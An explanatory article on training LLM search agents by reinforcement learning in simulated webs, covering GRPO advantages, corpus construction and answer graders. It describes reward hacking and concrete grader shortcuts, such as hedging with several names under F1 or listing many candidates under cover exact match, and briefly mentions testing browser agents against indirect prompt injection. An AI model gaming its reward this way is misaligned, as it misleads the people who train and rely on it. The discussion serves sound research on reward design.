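# Training search agents by reinforcement learning on a simulated web: reward design and shortcuts

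## What is a search agent, and how is it trained?

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by repeatedly searching and reading. It writes a query, reads the documents that a search program returns, and then either searches again or answers. An older method, retrieval-augmented generation, typically fetches documents once, using the user's question as the query, and the model writes its answer from them. In their survey *Deep Research*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) say the main difference is that the older method follows a fixed workflow, while a search agent decides its steps as it goes.

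Many developers now train search agents by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training then updates the model to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Searching the live web at this scale is slow and expensive, so trainers often substitute a simulated web, which is a stored or invented collection of pages with a search program that the trainers run themselves. Because the update depends only on the score, an agent may learn to do good research or to do something else that scores just as well.

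### One question, from first query to answer

A multi-hop question requires finding several facts in sequence, each leading to the next. One example asks for the city and state where the singer whose name is on the perfume Curious was born. A search agent must identify the singer before it can look up the birthplace, so splitting such a question into separate queries at the outset works badly.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete rollout on this question, meaning one full attempt from first query to final answer. The agent was trained from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. It first wrote that it had to identify the singer, then wrote the query "Curious fragrance information" between two markers that set queries apart from other text. At the closing marker, the surrounding program stopped the model, ran the search and pasted the results into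 the text. The results included an encyclopedia passage attributing the perfume to Britney Spears. The model then wrote a second query, "Britney Spears birthplace", and got back a passage that places her birth in McComb, Mississippi.

That was enough to answer, but the agent searched a third time, for the location of McComb, and learned that it is a city in Pike County, Mississippi. It then wrote "McComb, Mississippi" between the answer markers, which ended the rollout. Jin and colleagues interpret the extra search as the model verifying its own conclusion. The reasoning just before the search looks more like confusion, because the model wrote "McComb, Mississippi" and then wrote that it needed to find out which city and state that was. The answer matched the reference and would have earned the same reward without the third search.

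In this design the search program returns passages of text directly, so the agent needs no separate action to read a result. Agents built for the open web usually do need a separate action. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents with two tools. The first returns a list of web addresses with short descriptions. The second takes an address and a question, fetches the page, and has a small language model write a brief answer from the page's content. To answer the perfume question with these tools, an agent would search for the perfume, open a promising page to get the singer's name, search for her birthplace, open another page, and then answer.

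Rollouts have since grown much longer. Jin and colleagues allowed at most four actions, just enough for the three searches and the answer. In its December 2026 announcement, *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reports that a single attempt at a research task often takes more than 100 searches. It trained its new agent with up to 150 tool calls per attempt.

### What the trainers have to supply

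Training needs questions with reference answers, a corpus, a retriever and a grader. The corpus is the collection of documents the agent can search, and the retriever is the program that takes a query and returns documents from the corpus. Together they make up the simulated web.

Search-R1 took its questions from two public datasets, Natural Questions, where one lookup often suffices, and HotpotQA, which is multi-hop. The agent searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia using E5, a model that represents queries and passages as lists of numbers and matches them by closeness. Each query returned the three best passages. Agents trained with one, three and five passages per query had average scores of 0.375, 0.431 and 0.400 across seven test sets. Jin and colleagues suspect that one passage too often misses the needed fact, while five bring in enough irrelevant text to steer the model away from using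 search results at all.

A grader turns a rollout into a reward. Here it was exact match, a string comparison that gives 1 if the text between the answer markers matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Other trainers use a second language model as judge. Either way, this is an outcome reward, because it depends only on the final answer.

### How a reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next action. Wan and colleagues define the state as all the text so far, including the question and any search results, and an action as the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In their formulation, every reward is zero until the rollout ends, when the model receives a single numerical reward.

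So a rollout of perhaps thousands of tokens earns one score, and the training method has to turn that score into an adjustment for each token. It needs a baseline first. A reward of 1 means little on a question that the policy nearly always gets right, and a lot on one that it nearly always gets wrong. An established method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict the expected reward at each point in the text, and that second model is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy attempts the same question several times, and the average reward of those attempts serves as the baseline. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

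$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the perfume question and two of them end in the right answer. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for each correct rollout and 0.0625 for each wrong one. They add up to 1.5, and dividing by eight and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (This follows the version of the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the size of the group. Dividing by one less, as some statistical software does, gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

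With rewards of only 0 and 1, the advantages depend on nothing but the share of correct rollouts:

| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. Near those extremes, the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the method's trade-offs. A rollout that is the only success in its group of eight therefore gets the largest positive advantage, regardless of what it contains.

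The update then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one. Two mechanisms limit how far the model changes. The first removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved more than a set fraction from its old value (20 per cent either way in Search-R1). The second is a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before training.

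In the outcome-reward version of GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the perfume rollout is one of two successes in eight, its needless third search gets +1.73, the same as its two useful searches. A rollout that found Britney Spears with a good first query but then got her birthplace wrong would get −0.58 on every token, including those in the good query. Over many thousands of rollouts, these errors in credit should average out, since useful queries appear more often in successes than in failures, but the averaging also favours any other behaviour that appears more often in successes.

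### Why retrieved text stays out of the update

Most of the text in the perfume rollout came from Wikipedia, including a list of the perfume's notes. The policy wrote only a few lines of reasoning, three short queries and an answer. If the update treated all tokens alike, it would also train the policy to produce the Wikipedia text when the rollout succeeded and to avoid it when the rollout failed, even though the policy didn't write that text.

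Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens. They mark each token 1 if the policy wrote it and 0 if the retriever supplied it, and compute the update from only the tokens marked 1. The search results stay in the text the model reads, so its next query and its answer still depend on them. The seven-billion-parameter agent averaged 0.431 across the seven test sets with masking and 0.343 without it. A three-billion-parameter version gained less, averaging 0.303 with masking and 0.262 without it, and it scored slightly higher without masking on two of the multi-hop sets.

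### Search-R1 as a starting recipe

Search-R1 appeared in March 2025, and many later systems are variations on it. Its appeal was that it gave the model little guidance. The prompt specified how to mark reasoning, queries and answers, and the model could search any number of times or not at all. Training used no worked examples and gave no bonus for correct formatting. If the model produced neither a query nor an answer, the program inserted a sentence telling it to rethink. Responses got shorter over the first 100 training steps as filler dropped out, then longer as the model searched more often. The best seven-billion-parameter version reached the average of 0.431 given above, compared with 0.304 for retrieval-augmented generation with the same retriever and corpus.

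That best version used PPO. The same base model trained with GRPO averaged 0.350, but GRPO did slightly better than PPO on the other three models that Jin and colleagues compared at these sizes. GRPO learned faster, but its reward was more likely to collapse late in training. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, used GRPO from the start, also without any supervised reasoning steps. Wan and colleagues later got better results per training sample from a relative of GRPO called RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. They attributed the improvement to RLOO updating only on rollouts from the current policy, not to the difference in the formula.

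Later agents keep more of Search-R1's format than of its training. *DeepStress* (2026), which stress-tests several of them, describes one, ASearcher, that has the same cycle of marked reasoning, query, results and answer. Ai2's earlier agent, DR Tulu, first imitated worked examples and then trained with GRPO against rubrics (lists of grading criteria) that changed during training. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, describes a successor that skips the imitation stage and uses a corpus built around the training questions instead of a ready-made Wikipedia index. Search-R1's performance is well out of date. When Wan and colleagues ran it on ten benchmarks, it averaged 50.87 per cent, against 71.07 for their own best agent of the same size, which differed in its algorithm, training questions, grader and access to the live web.

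### What counts as reward hacking

In 2016 researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. The score included points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored about 20 per cent higher than human players without needing to finish the race. Reward hacking like this can occur whenever unwanted behaviour can raise the reward, even if the agent does not intend to cheat. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells this case along with similar ones, and says that agents that farmed points in another game, NetHack, "did not know that this behavior was undesirable".

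Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It involves two reward functions, the true one, which captures what the designer wants, and a proxy, which the training actually uses. Write J₁(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π earns and J₂(π) for its average true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

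$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. For a search agent, the proxy might be exact match, and the true reward a measure of whether the agent established the answer from evidence. Suppose one policy researches every question and gets 40 in 100 right, while another copies the reference answers from a page that should not have been in the corpus and gets 90 right. The second policy has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward.

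Skalse and colleagues also proved that hackability is very hard to avoid. If the policies under consideration include every possible way of mixing actions at random, two reward functions avoid it only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The theorem shows that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but not that training would ever make that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by an actual outcome, in which a policy optimized for the proxy ends up with lower true reward than the base policy used for comparison. By that definition, an agent that learned some real research along with a few tricks might not count, provided it still did better than the base policy. Work on search agents generally needs a looser definition, in which reward hacking means raising the measured reward by a shortcut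 without doing the intended task. A shortcut is any way of earning the reward without the research that the question was meant to require.

Further training makes a hack more common because the hack earns the reward, but it pushes against an honest mistake like the one Jin and colleagues print beside the perfume rollout. There, a model trained without search identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered Houston, which was wrong and earned nothing.

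Memorised knowledge is harder to separate, because it earns the reward without any research. A model that has memorised where Britney Spears was born can answer correctly at once, and the Search-R1 prompt explicitly allows this. The answer is true and the grader and corpus have worked properly, but the question is a poor test of searching for that model. The usual check is closed-book accuracy, which is how often the model answers correctly with search switched off. For the instruction-tuned seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, it averaged 0.181 before any of this training. Reinforcement learning without a search engine raised that to 0.271, and training with one took the same model to 0.385, so a little under half of the improvement was available without searching. Closed-book accuracy varies widely between datasets. Before training, the model correctly answered 41 per cent of the questions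 in TriviaQA, a trivia collection, but only 3 per cent of those in the multi-hop set MuSiQue.

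## Why train on a simulated web, and how is one built?

Training a search agent by reinforcement learning requires many searches, because each question gets several rollouts, each rollout may contain dozens of queries, and this repeats over hundreds of updates. Ai2 estimates that a single training run can generate roughly 10 million queries, and it paid around $5,000 in search fees for each run of its first DR Tulu agent. A simulated web eliminates most of these fees. It also avoids search companies' rate limits, lets trainers control what the agent reads, and keeps a half-trained model away from real websites.

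### What live search costs

For DR Tulu 2, Ai2 compared training in its simulated environments with training on the live web. Search fees were $17.52 in simulation and $4,548 on the live web. The average rollout spent 0.8 seconds waiting for search results in simulation and 186 seconds on the live web. For the simulation, Ai2 searched the web only while building the environments, and every later query went to a local corpus at no charge. The fee comparison excludes the cost of the machines that serve the corpus and the model that writes the training questions.

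*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search engine with a language model, and its cost comparison includes hardware as well as search fees. For a 12-hour run of about 64,000 queries, Google results bought through a commercial service would cost $586.70. Renting processors for the substitute model would cost $17.70 for a version with three billion parameters and $70.80 for one with 14 billion. The run also had about 64,000 rollouts, so the agent searched only about once per rollout. If it searched 100 times per rollout, the bill for Google results would be a hundred times larger, though the agent would also need much more of the substitute model's time.

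The saving depends heavily on the search service. The price in *ZeroSearch* works out at about 0.9 cents per query. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one pass through 30,000 questions, with eight rollouts per question and three searches per rollout, takes 720,000 queries and costs just over $500, or about 0.07 cents per query.

Live search services limit request rates, and paying more doesn't remove the limits. Ai2's chart of training speed assumes that a live service accepts 300 requests per second. At that rate, 10 million queries take more than nine hours, however many processors the trainers add. With local retrieval, training speed keeps rising as they add processors. The rate limit also affects what an agent can practise. According to Ai2, earlier open agents trained with context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens,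 and some were limited to as few as 10 tool calls per attempt. DR Tulu 2 trained with a window of 128,000 tokens.

### Control and safety

A live search engine can change its ranking, lose a page or fail during a training run. GRPO scores each rollout against other attempts at the same question, so if the engine behaves differently between attempts, some of the difference in reward comes from the engine rather than the policy's choices. A stored corpus with a fixed retriever returns the same passages for the same query every time, and other researchers can rerun the experiment.

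Sun and colleagues found that reward rose more smoothly with their substitute model than with Google. They attribute this to having no control over the quality of Google's results. Poor results early in training may keep the policy from learning the task, and very good results later may leave it with too little to learn.

Large laboratories now also have a security reason for using a simulated web. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, announced offline environments for training and evaluating its most advanced models. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these models now search and browse a cached copy of the web throughout training. OpenAI's stated reason is that alignment research, monitoring systems and the security of internet infrastructure are not yet good enough for live access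 during such training. Two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Google has built a sealed web called Mirror Dimension, which Europa Press' *Google crea un internet aislado y realista* (2026) describes as a place to test and train agents that navigate websites. It holds thousands of sites, according to Монахова's *Google создала «копию интернета» для обучения ИИ-агентов*. Webrazzi's *Google'dan yapay zeka ajanları için simüle edilmiş internet ortamı* (2026) says Google can also use it to check how well the agents in its Chrome browser withstand indirect prompt injection, in which text on a web page gives an agent instructions that did not come from its user. These agents need sites that respond to their actions because they carry out tasks on websites, while an agent that only answers questions can manage with stored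 text.

### Where the pages come from

Simulated webs for search agents differ mainly in the origin of their pages, which determines how much the trainers can control.

| Simulated web | Origin of the pages | What the trainers control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed snapshot | An existing collection, such as Wikipedia as it stood in 2018 | Which passages the agent can find | Questions from elsewhere may not match the pages |
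| Model as search engine | A language model writes them for each query | How helpful the results are | Nothing keeps the pages true or consistent |
| Cached web pages | Trainers fetch real pages in advance | Which subjects and questions the corpus covers | An unforeseen query may find nothing useful |
| Invented corpus | A language model writes them from a database of made-up facts | Every important fact, and the route to each answer | The pages are tidier than the real web |

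Search-R1's Wikipedia index is a fixed snapshot. Others have used millions of general web pages from collections assembled to train language models. Both are easy to set up, but Chen and colleagues note that agents trained on ready-made collections have often done worse than agents trained with live search. Zhang and colleagues add that modern language models have already been trained on most of Wikipedia, so a policy may answer from memory instead of practising search.

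### A language model that plays the search engine

A language model can write plausible search results from what it learned in training, but they don't read much like real ones, so Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a model to serve as the simulator. They first had a model answer questions with a real search engine and saved its queries and the documents it received. A language model then labelled each document "useful" if it held enough information to answer the query and "noisy" if it didn't. They trained the simulator to write both kinds, depending on whether its prompt contains the word "useful" or "noisy". It returns five documents of about 30 words each for every query.

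That word lets the trainers set the difficulty. Let t be the share of training completed, from 0 to 1. With the default settings in *ZeroSearch*, the simulator writes noisy documents with probability

$$P(t) = P_0 + (P_1 - P_0) \cdot \frac{4^t - 1}{3}$$

where P₀ is the probability at the start and P₁ the probability at the end. For the seven-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the probability went from 0 to 0.75. Halfway through training, 4 to the power of one half is 2, so the fraction is one third and the probability is 0.25. Three quarters of the way through it is 0.46. The results therefore get worse slowly at first and faster towards the end.

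Sun and colleagues compared this schedule with a run that kept the probability at 0.5. For the three-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the average score on seven question sets was 34.47 with the schedule and 32.59 without it. They conclude that going from easy to hard helps. But for that policy the schedule ran only from 0 to 0.25, so the other run had at least twice as much noise at every step. The gain may have come from less noise overall rather than from the order.

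The main test was whether an agent trained this way could use a real search engine. Sun and colleagues trained the same three-billion-parameter policy with different simulators, then tested every version on live Google search:

| Search engine during training | Average score on Google |
|---|---|
| Google | 32.81 |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 3 billion parameters | 30.47 |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 7 billion parameters | 33.53 |
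| Fine-tuned simulator, 14 billion parameters | 34.47 |
| Simulator without fine-tuning, 14 billion parameters | 31.50 |

Before training, the policy scored 8.82, so even training with the weakest simulator improved it a good deal. For short factual questions, a good simulator probably trains an agent about as well as Google does. Sun and colleagues say that the largest simulator surpasses Google, but its lead is only 1.66 points. Replacing the reinforcement learning algorithm with PPO lowered the score by 1.8 points, putting the agent just below the one trained on Google.

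The simulator's prompt includes the question and the reference answer, to make up for the facts a small model lacks. This makes its results less like those of real search. Sun and colleagues observe that useful documents consistently contain the correct answer, so a careless query may return the leaked answer as readily as a good one. The prompt doesn't supply the facts around the answer, and the simulator can get those wrong. In one printed example, for a query about who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, a simulated document correctly puts Tom Dumoulin second but puts Geraint Thomas, who won the race, third.

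The simulator also writes new documents for each query, so two searches in the same rollout can return contradictory pages. This matters little when one search is enough, but tasks that require a long chain of searches need consistent pages, and Zhang and colleagues consider the method often insufficient for them.

### DR-Anything: real pages gathered around the questions

DR-Anything, the framework behind DR Tulu 2, stores real web pages and builds the questions and corpus together. The trainers supply a collection of documents and as few as 100 seeds. A seed can be a name, a fact, a user's query or a document users clicked on.

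An existing search agent starts from each seed and explores the collection. Chen and colleagues call what it gathers "privileged information" because the agent being trained does not start with it. The exploring agent uses this information to write a question and a verifier (the criteria for judging an answer). Because it has already read the evidence, it can write a question that requires several documents and still know what a correct answer must contain.

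The next step is to make the corpus resemble the web. If the corpus held only the documents behind the questions, the agent would have little to sift through. DR-Anything therefore simulates the queries an agent would be likely to make for each question, runs them once on the live web, and stores the top results. After that, a local retriever handles every search.

Suppose a seed is the name of a company. The exploring agent might read several years of its financial filings, notice that the company's debt rose sharply after an acquisition, and write a question about the cause, with the relevant figures in the verifier. Likely queries would combine the company's name with phrases such as "long-term debt" or "annual report". The results might include news stories, investors' summaries and filings from other years. During training, the new agent would have to find the right filing among them.

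Chen and colleagues built three environments this way, for general web search, financial filings and the synthesis of scientific literature. Earlier methods for local corpora focused on questions about named entities. The short answers to these questions are easy to check, but the questions cover only a small part of what people ask research agents to do. Chen and colleagues trained DR Tulu 2 in the three environments one after another, and its average performance kept improving as they added science and finance, including on tests outside those fields.

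Chen and colleagues also varied the environment while keeping the questions the same. Agents trained on the pages gathered by DR-Anything did better than those trained on a fixed local corpus such as Wikipedia. To their surprise, an agent trained with a weaker retriever searched more persistently and was more accurate on the live web than one trained with a stronger retriever. A plausible explanation is that a strong retriever finds the right page even for a clumsy query, so the agent gets little practice at trying again.

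The method depends on predicting agents' queries well. If an agent makes an unusual but sensible query during training, the live web might have an ideal page while the local corpus can return only its closest match. Training could then favour conventional queries. Any such effect seems to have been small, since Chen and colleagues report that their agents did as well on the live web as agents trained on it.

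### Questions that don't match the corpus

DR-Anything writes its questions from documents it already has. Search-R1 took its questions from public datasets and its corpus from Wikipedia, and Zhang and colleagues argue that such combinations corrupt the reward. If the reference answer is outdated or wrong, an agent is rewarded for making up that answer and receives no reward for finding the correct one.

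One question in Search-R1's training data asks for India's rank by nominal GDP. The reference answer is "seventh", but Zhang and colleagues give the correct rank as fourth. Suppose that six of eight rollouts answer "fourth" and two guess "seventh". Under GRPO, each guess gets an advantage of +1.73 and each correct answer gets −0.58, so training makes the agent more likely to guess "seventh". Another question asks for the name of the monkey in *The Lion King*. The reference answer is "Kwaheri", so an agent that correctly answers "Rafiki" is marked wrong.

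To find out how common such problems are, Zhang and colleagues had a language model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, review the training questions. It flagged 20.64 per cent of them:

| Problem | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The answer changes over time | 12.75% |
| The question is unclear | 4.71% |
| The reference answer is wrong | 2.82% |
| The question mixes languages | 0.36% |

These figures probably overstate the mismatch with the corpus. The largest group is questions whose answers have changed since the datasets were made, but Search-R1's copy of Wikipedia is about as old as the datasets. An agent that searched it for India's rank could well find "seventh" and earn the reward. Zhang and colleagues reply that such a question doesn't say which year it means, so the agent has to guess which figure the reference answer uses. The agent may also know the newer answer from its original training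 and skip the search. Both problems are real, but neither would affect every question in the group. Wrong reference answers harm training more directly, but they make up less than 3 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also blame the data for a collapse in Search-R1's training. In its public logs, the reward fluctuated and then collapsed after about 160 steps, while the reward in their own system rose steadily. But the two systems differ in their questions, corpus, tools and settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The training algorithm also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the seven-billion-parameter Search-R1 averaged 52.63 when trained with PPO and 39.70 with GRPO, even though the training questions came from the same two datasets. Clean questions should help, but these results don't support the stronger claim in *SearchGym* that they are necessary for stable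 training. A better test would be to train the same agent twice, with and without the flagged questions.

### SearchGym: a world made of invented facts

SearchGym avoids mismatches by inventing the facts first and deriving both the pages and the questions from them. The facts form a knowledge graph, in which each person, place or organisation is a node and each relationship links two nodes. Zhang and colleagues build the environment in five steps.

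1. They define what the world may contain. A schema lists the types of entity, such as countries, cities and people, and the facts that each type can have. It also sets rules, such as that a city lies in only one country and that marriage links exactly two people.
2. A program fills the schema with fictional but plausible entities and connects them.
3. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes an encyclopedia page for each entity from a sheet of its facts. The model may add general description but no new names, dates, numbers or relationships. An extra fact could contradict another page or give a question a second correct answer.
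4. They test whether an agent could discover each link by searching. For a link from a person to a city, for example, they generate 15 queries and run them through the retriever. The link stays only if at least five of the queries return the city's page among the top results.
5. They join the remaining links into paths of up to 12 hops that never visit the same entity twice. A language model turns each path into a question that names the starting point but hides the answer and everything in between.

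A simple question follows one path. One printed test case goes from a person to a city, then to a country, then to that country's language. A parallel question, such as which of two people is older, compares the ends of two paths. In what Zhang and colleagues call a combo question, the answer to one path is the starting point of the next.

The finished world has about 3,600 pages and more than 41,000 questions, and cost $50 to generate. Zhang and colleagues describe every question as strictly solvable, but the test in step 4 supports only the weaker claim that the agent can find the evidence. On a long path, it may need several attempts at each hop, because a link can pass even if ten of its 15 queries miss the page. The test also checks only the retriever, not whether the language model worded the question clearly.

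The agent has one tool that returns short snippets with web addresses and another that opens a page. It trained with GRPO, first on simple questions of up to six hops, then on harder ones of up to 12. The reward measured how many words the answer shared with the reference answer. In a final stage, the agent switched from the invented world to Wikipedia and trained for another 200 steps on questions from public datasets. Zhang and colleagues call this a minimal alignment phase, meant to get the agent used to real documents. This extra training makes it harder to credit the invented world with the whole result.

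### How well SearchGym's agents did

The main comparison is with ASearcher, an agent whose developers released one version trained on the live web and another on a local corpus. All the agents below started from the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. They searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the seven question sets, and the live web for GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, two collections of harder research tasks. A language model judged the answers. In the two harder collections, a question counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded.

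| Agent | Training environment | Seven question sets | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | Live web | 54.64 | 38.83 | 32.00 |
| ASearcher | Local corpus | 56.61 | 26.21 | 43.00 |
| SearchGym | Invented corpus, then Wikipedia | 58.56 | 42.72 | 49.00 |

Across all nine tests, SearchGym's agent averaged 55.7 against 50.4 for the web-trained ASearcher, a relative improvement of 10.6 per cent. The improvement over the locally trained ASearcher was about 8 per cent. On GAIA, SearchGym's lead over the web-trained agent is thin, at four of 103 questions. Its 17-point lead on xbench-DeepSearch is more convincing. The locally trained ASearcher also beat the web-trained one on that test, by 11 points, so training on the live web did not guarantee a better agent.

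On the harder tests, SearchGym's agent also searched less and opened more pages than the web-trained ASearcher. It averaged 3.71 searches and 0.90 pages opened per question, compared with ASearcher's 5.92 and 0.07. Zhang and colleagues trained another version with no tool for opening pages, in which each search returned whole documents. It averaged 46.97 across their test groups, compared with 52.09 for the original. They think choosing which page to open taught the agent to assess sources. Mixing all the training questions together from the start lowered the average to 47.04, and leaving out the harder questions lowered it to 43.10.

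A larger claim doesn't hold up as well. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 54.96 for a three-billion-parameter Llama model, about 80 per cent higher than Search-R1 and ZeroSearch. Their scores for those two agents exactly match the ones Sun and colleagues published the year before, on every question set. Sun and colleagues used live Google search and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. A language model that judges meaning accepts many answers that an exact comparison rejects, so some of the 80 per cent gain probably comes from the change of grader.

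The invented world also provided a test that no model could pass from what it had learned before. Zhang and colleagues kept 642 questions out of training for this test. Before training, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model correctly answered 17.6 per cent of the simple questions and 3.3 per cent of the complex ones. After training, it scored 75.0 and 40.6 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2, the much larger model that had written the pages, scored 69.4 and 47.6 per cent. The comparison favours the trained agent, which had practised on the same 3,600 pages and may have learned some of their facts as well as how to search them.

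## How is an answer turned into a reward?

When a question has a short reference answer, the grader only has to compare it with the agent's answer. Trainers mostly use exact match, a word-overlap score called F1, or an LLM judge (a second language model that decides whether the answer is right). These graders often disagree about the same answer, which matters more in training than in testing because training shifts the policy towards whatever the grader rewards.

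### Exact match and F1

Both string comparisons first normalise the text, usually by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) defines exact match for an answer a and a set 𝒜 of accepted reference answers as

$$R_{\text{EM}}(a, \mathcal{A}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{norm}(a) = \text{norm}(a^*) \text{ for some } a^* \in \mathcal{A} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

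F1 gives partial credit. Let G be the set of words in the agent's answer and T the set of words in the reference. Precision, P, is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the answer. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2\,|G \cap T|}{|G| + |T|}$$

Suppose the reference is "Marie Curie" and the agent answers "Marie Sklodowska Curie". The strings differ, so exact match gives 0. Two of the answer's three words appear in the reference, and both of the reference's words appear in the answer. Precision is therefore 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, which seems fair. Other answers to the same question fare less sensibly:

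| Answer | Is it right? | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Marie Sklodowska Curie | Yes | 0 | 0.8 |
| Maria Skłodowska | Yes, her name at birth | 0 | 0 |
| Pierre Curie | No, her husband | 0 | 0.5 |
| Marie Curie, Lise Meitner | It names two people | 0 | 0.67 |

The last row shows how an agent can hedge. If it can't decide between the two physicists, picking one gives an average reward of 0.5, while naming both guarantees 0.67. Under exact match, naming both gives a reward of 0.

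Wan and colleagues compared F1 with an LLM judge on 1,176 answers and sorted the errors. F1 gave 0.67 to two wrong answers, "June 3, 1943" for 2 June 1943 and "Laurel McGraw Wagner" for Lauren McGraw Wagner. It gave 0 to three correct ones, "Second" for "2", "Trojans" for "the Trojan side", and "56,000" for "56000". Deleting the comma would have made the last pair identical, so the code probably replaced it with a space. A policy trained with F1 as its reward can learn to avoid correct answers because of details like this.

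Exact match also rejects all of these, including the wrong ones. It rarely accepts a wrong answer if the reference is correct. It accepts correct guesses, but so do the other graders.

Sun and colleagues chose F1 for *ZeroSearch* because, in early experiments with exact match, the policy wrote very long answers, which raised the chance of including the right one. By the definition above, a long answer can't match a short reference, so their check may have accepted any answer that contained the reference. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls this looser test cover exact match. Under it, an agent can list fifty candidates without lowering its reward, whereas each extra word lowers F1.

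### A judge that answers yes or no

An LLM judge can treat "Maria Skłodowska" and "Marie Curie" as the same answer. The judge that Song and colleagues used for testing is given the question, the reference and the agent's answer, and outputs "True" if the answer fully agrees with the reference in meaning and key information, and "False" otherwise. As a reward, these outputs become 1 and 0. Shi and colleagues generalise this by defining the reward as the judge's average score over a set of criteria. A short answer needs only one criterion, while a long one needs a rubric.

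Wan and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with F1 as the reward, then repeated the training, replacing F1 with a cheap judge model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and changing nothing else. The judge-trained agent did substantially better on their ten benchmarks. But the grader on those benchmarks was Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model from the same family as the training judge, so some of the agent's lead may come from phrasing answers in a way that such judges accept.

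The smaller judge seems accurate on this task. It agreed with the larger one on 97.62 per cent of the 1,176 answers. Wan and colleagues examined the 28 disagreements by hand and found that the smaller judge was wrong in 15 of them, 11 times by being too strict and four times by being too lenient. The larger judge was wrong in the other 13, always by being too strict. This comparison would miss errors that both judges made, though a separate check of 100 of the larger judge's verdicts found strong agreement with human readers.

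### Extra terms for format, searching and length

A search works only if the policy writes its query between the right markers, so some trainers also pay for correct formatting. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, a follow-up to Search-R1, used this scheme:

| | Correct format | Incorrect format |
|---|---|---|
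| Right answer | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Wrong answer | λ | 0 |

Jin, Yoon and colleagues set λ to 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the size of the model. Above 0.5, a well-formatted wrong answer would earn more than a badly formatted right one. With PPO, the format reward raised the average score of the three-billion-parameter base model from 0.303 to 0.389, but raised the seven-billion-parameter base model's score only from 0.431 to 0.434. Across all 12 comparisons, the score rose in eight and fell in four, although they describe the improvement as consistent. Base models gained in five of six cases, and models already trained to follow instructions gained in three of six.

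Wan and colleagues found that a format reward made almost no difference, possibly because they started from an instruction-tuned model. When a model already follows the format, nearly every rollout gets the bonus, so it mostly cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward.

Song and colleagues added a reward for searching in a short first stage of training on 350 questions. The agent received 0.5 for searching at least once, whatever the query, and 0.5 for correct format, regardless of its answer. In the second stage, they replaced both rewards with the F1 score, minus 2 for incorrect format. A perfect answer in the wrong format then scored −1, less than a wrong answer in the correct format.

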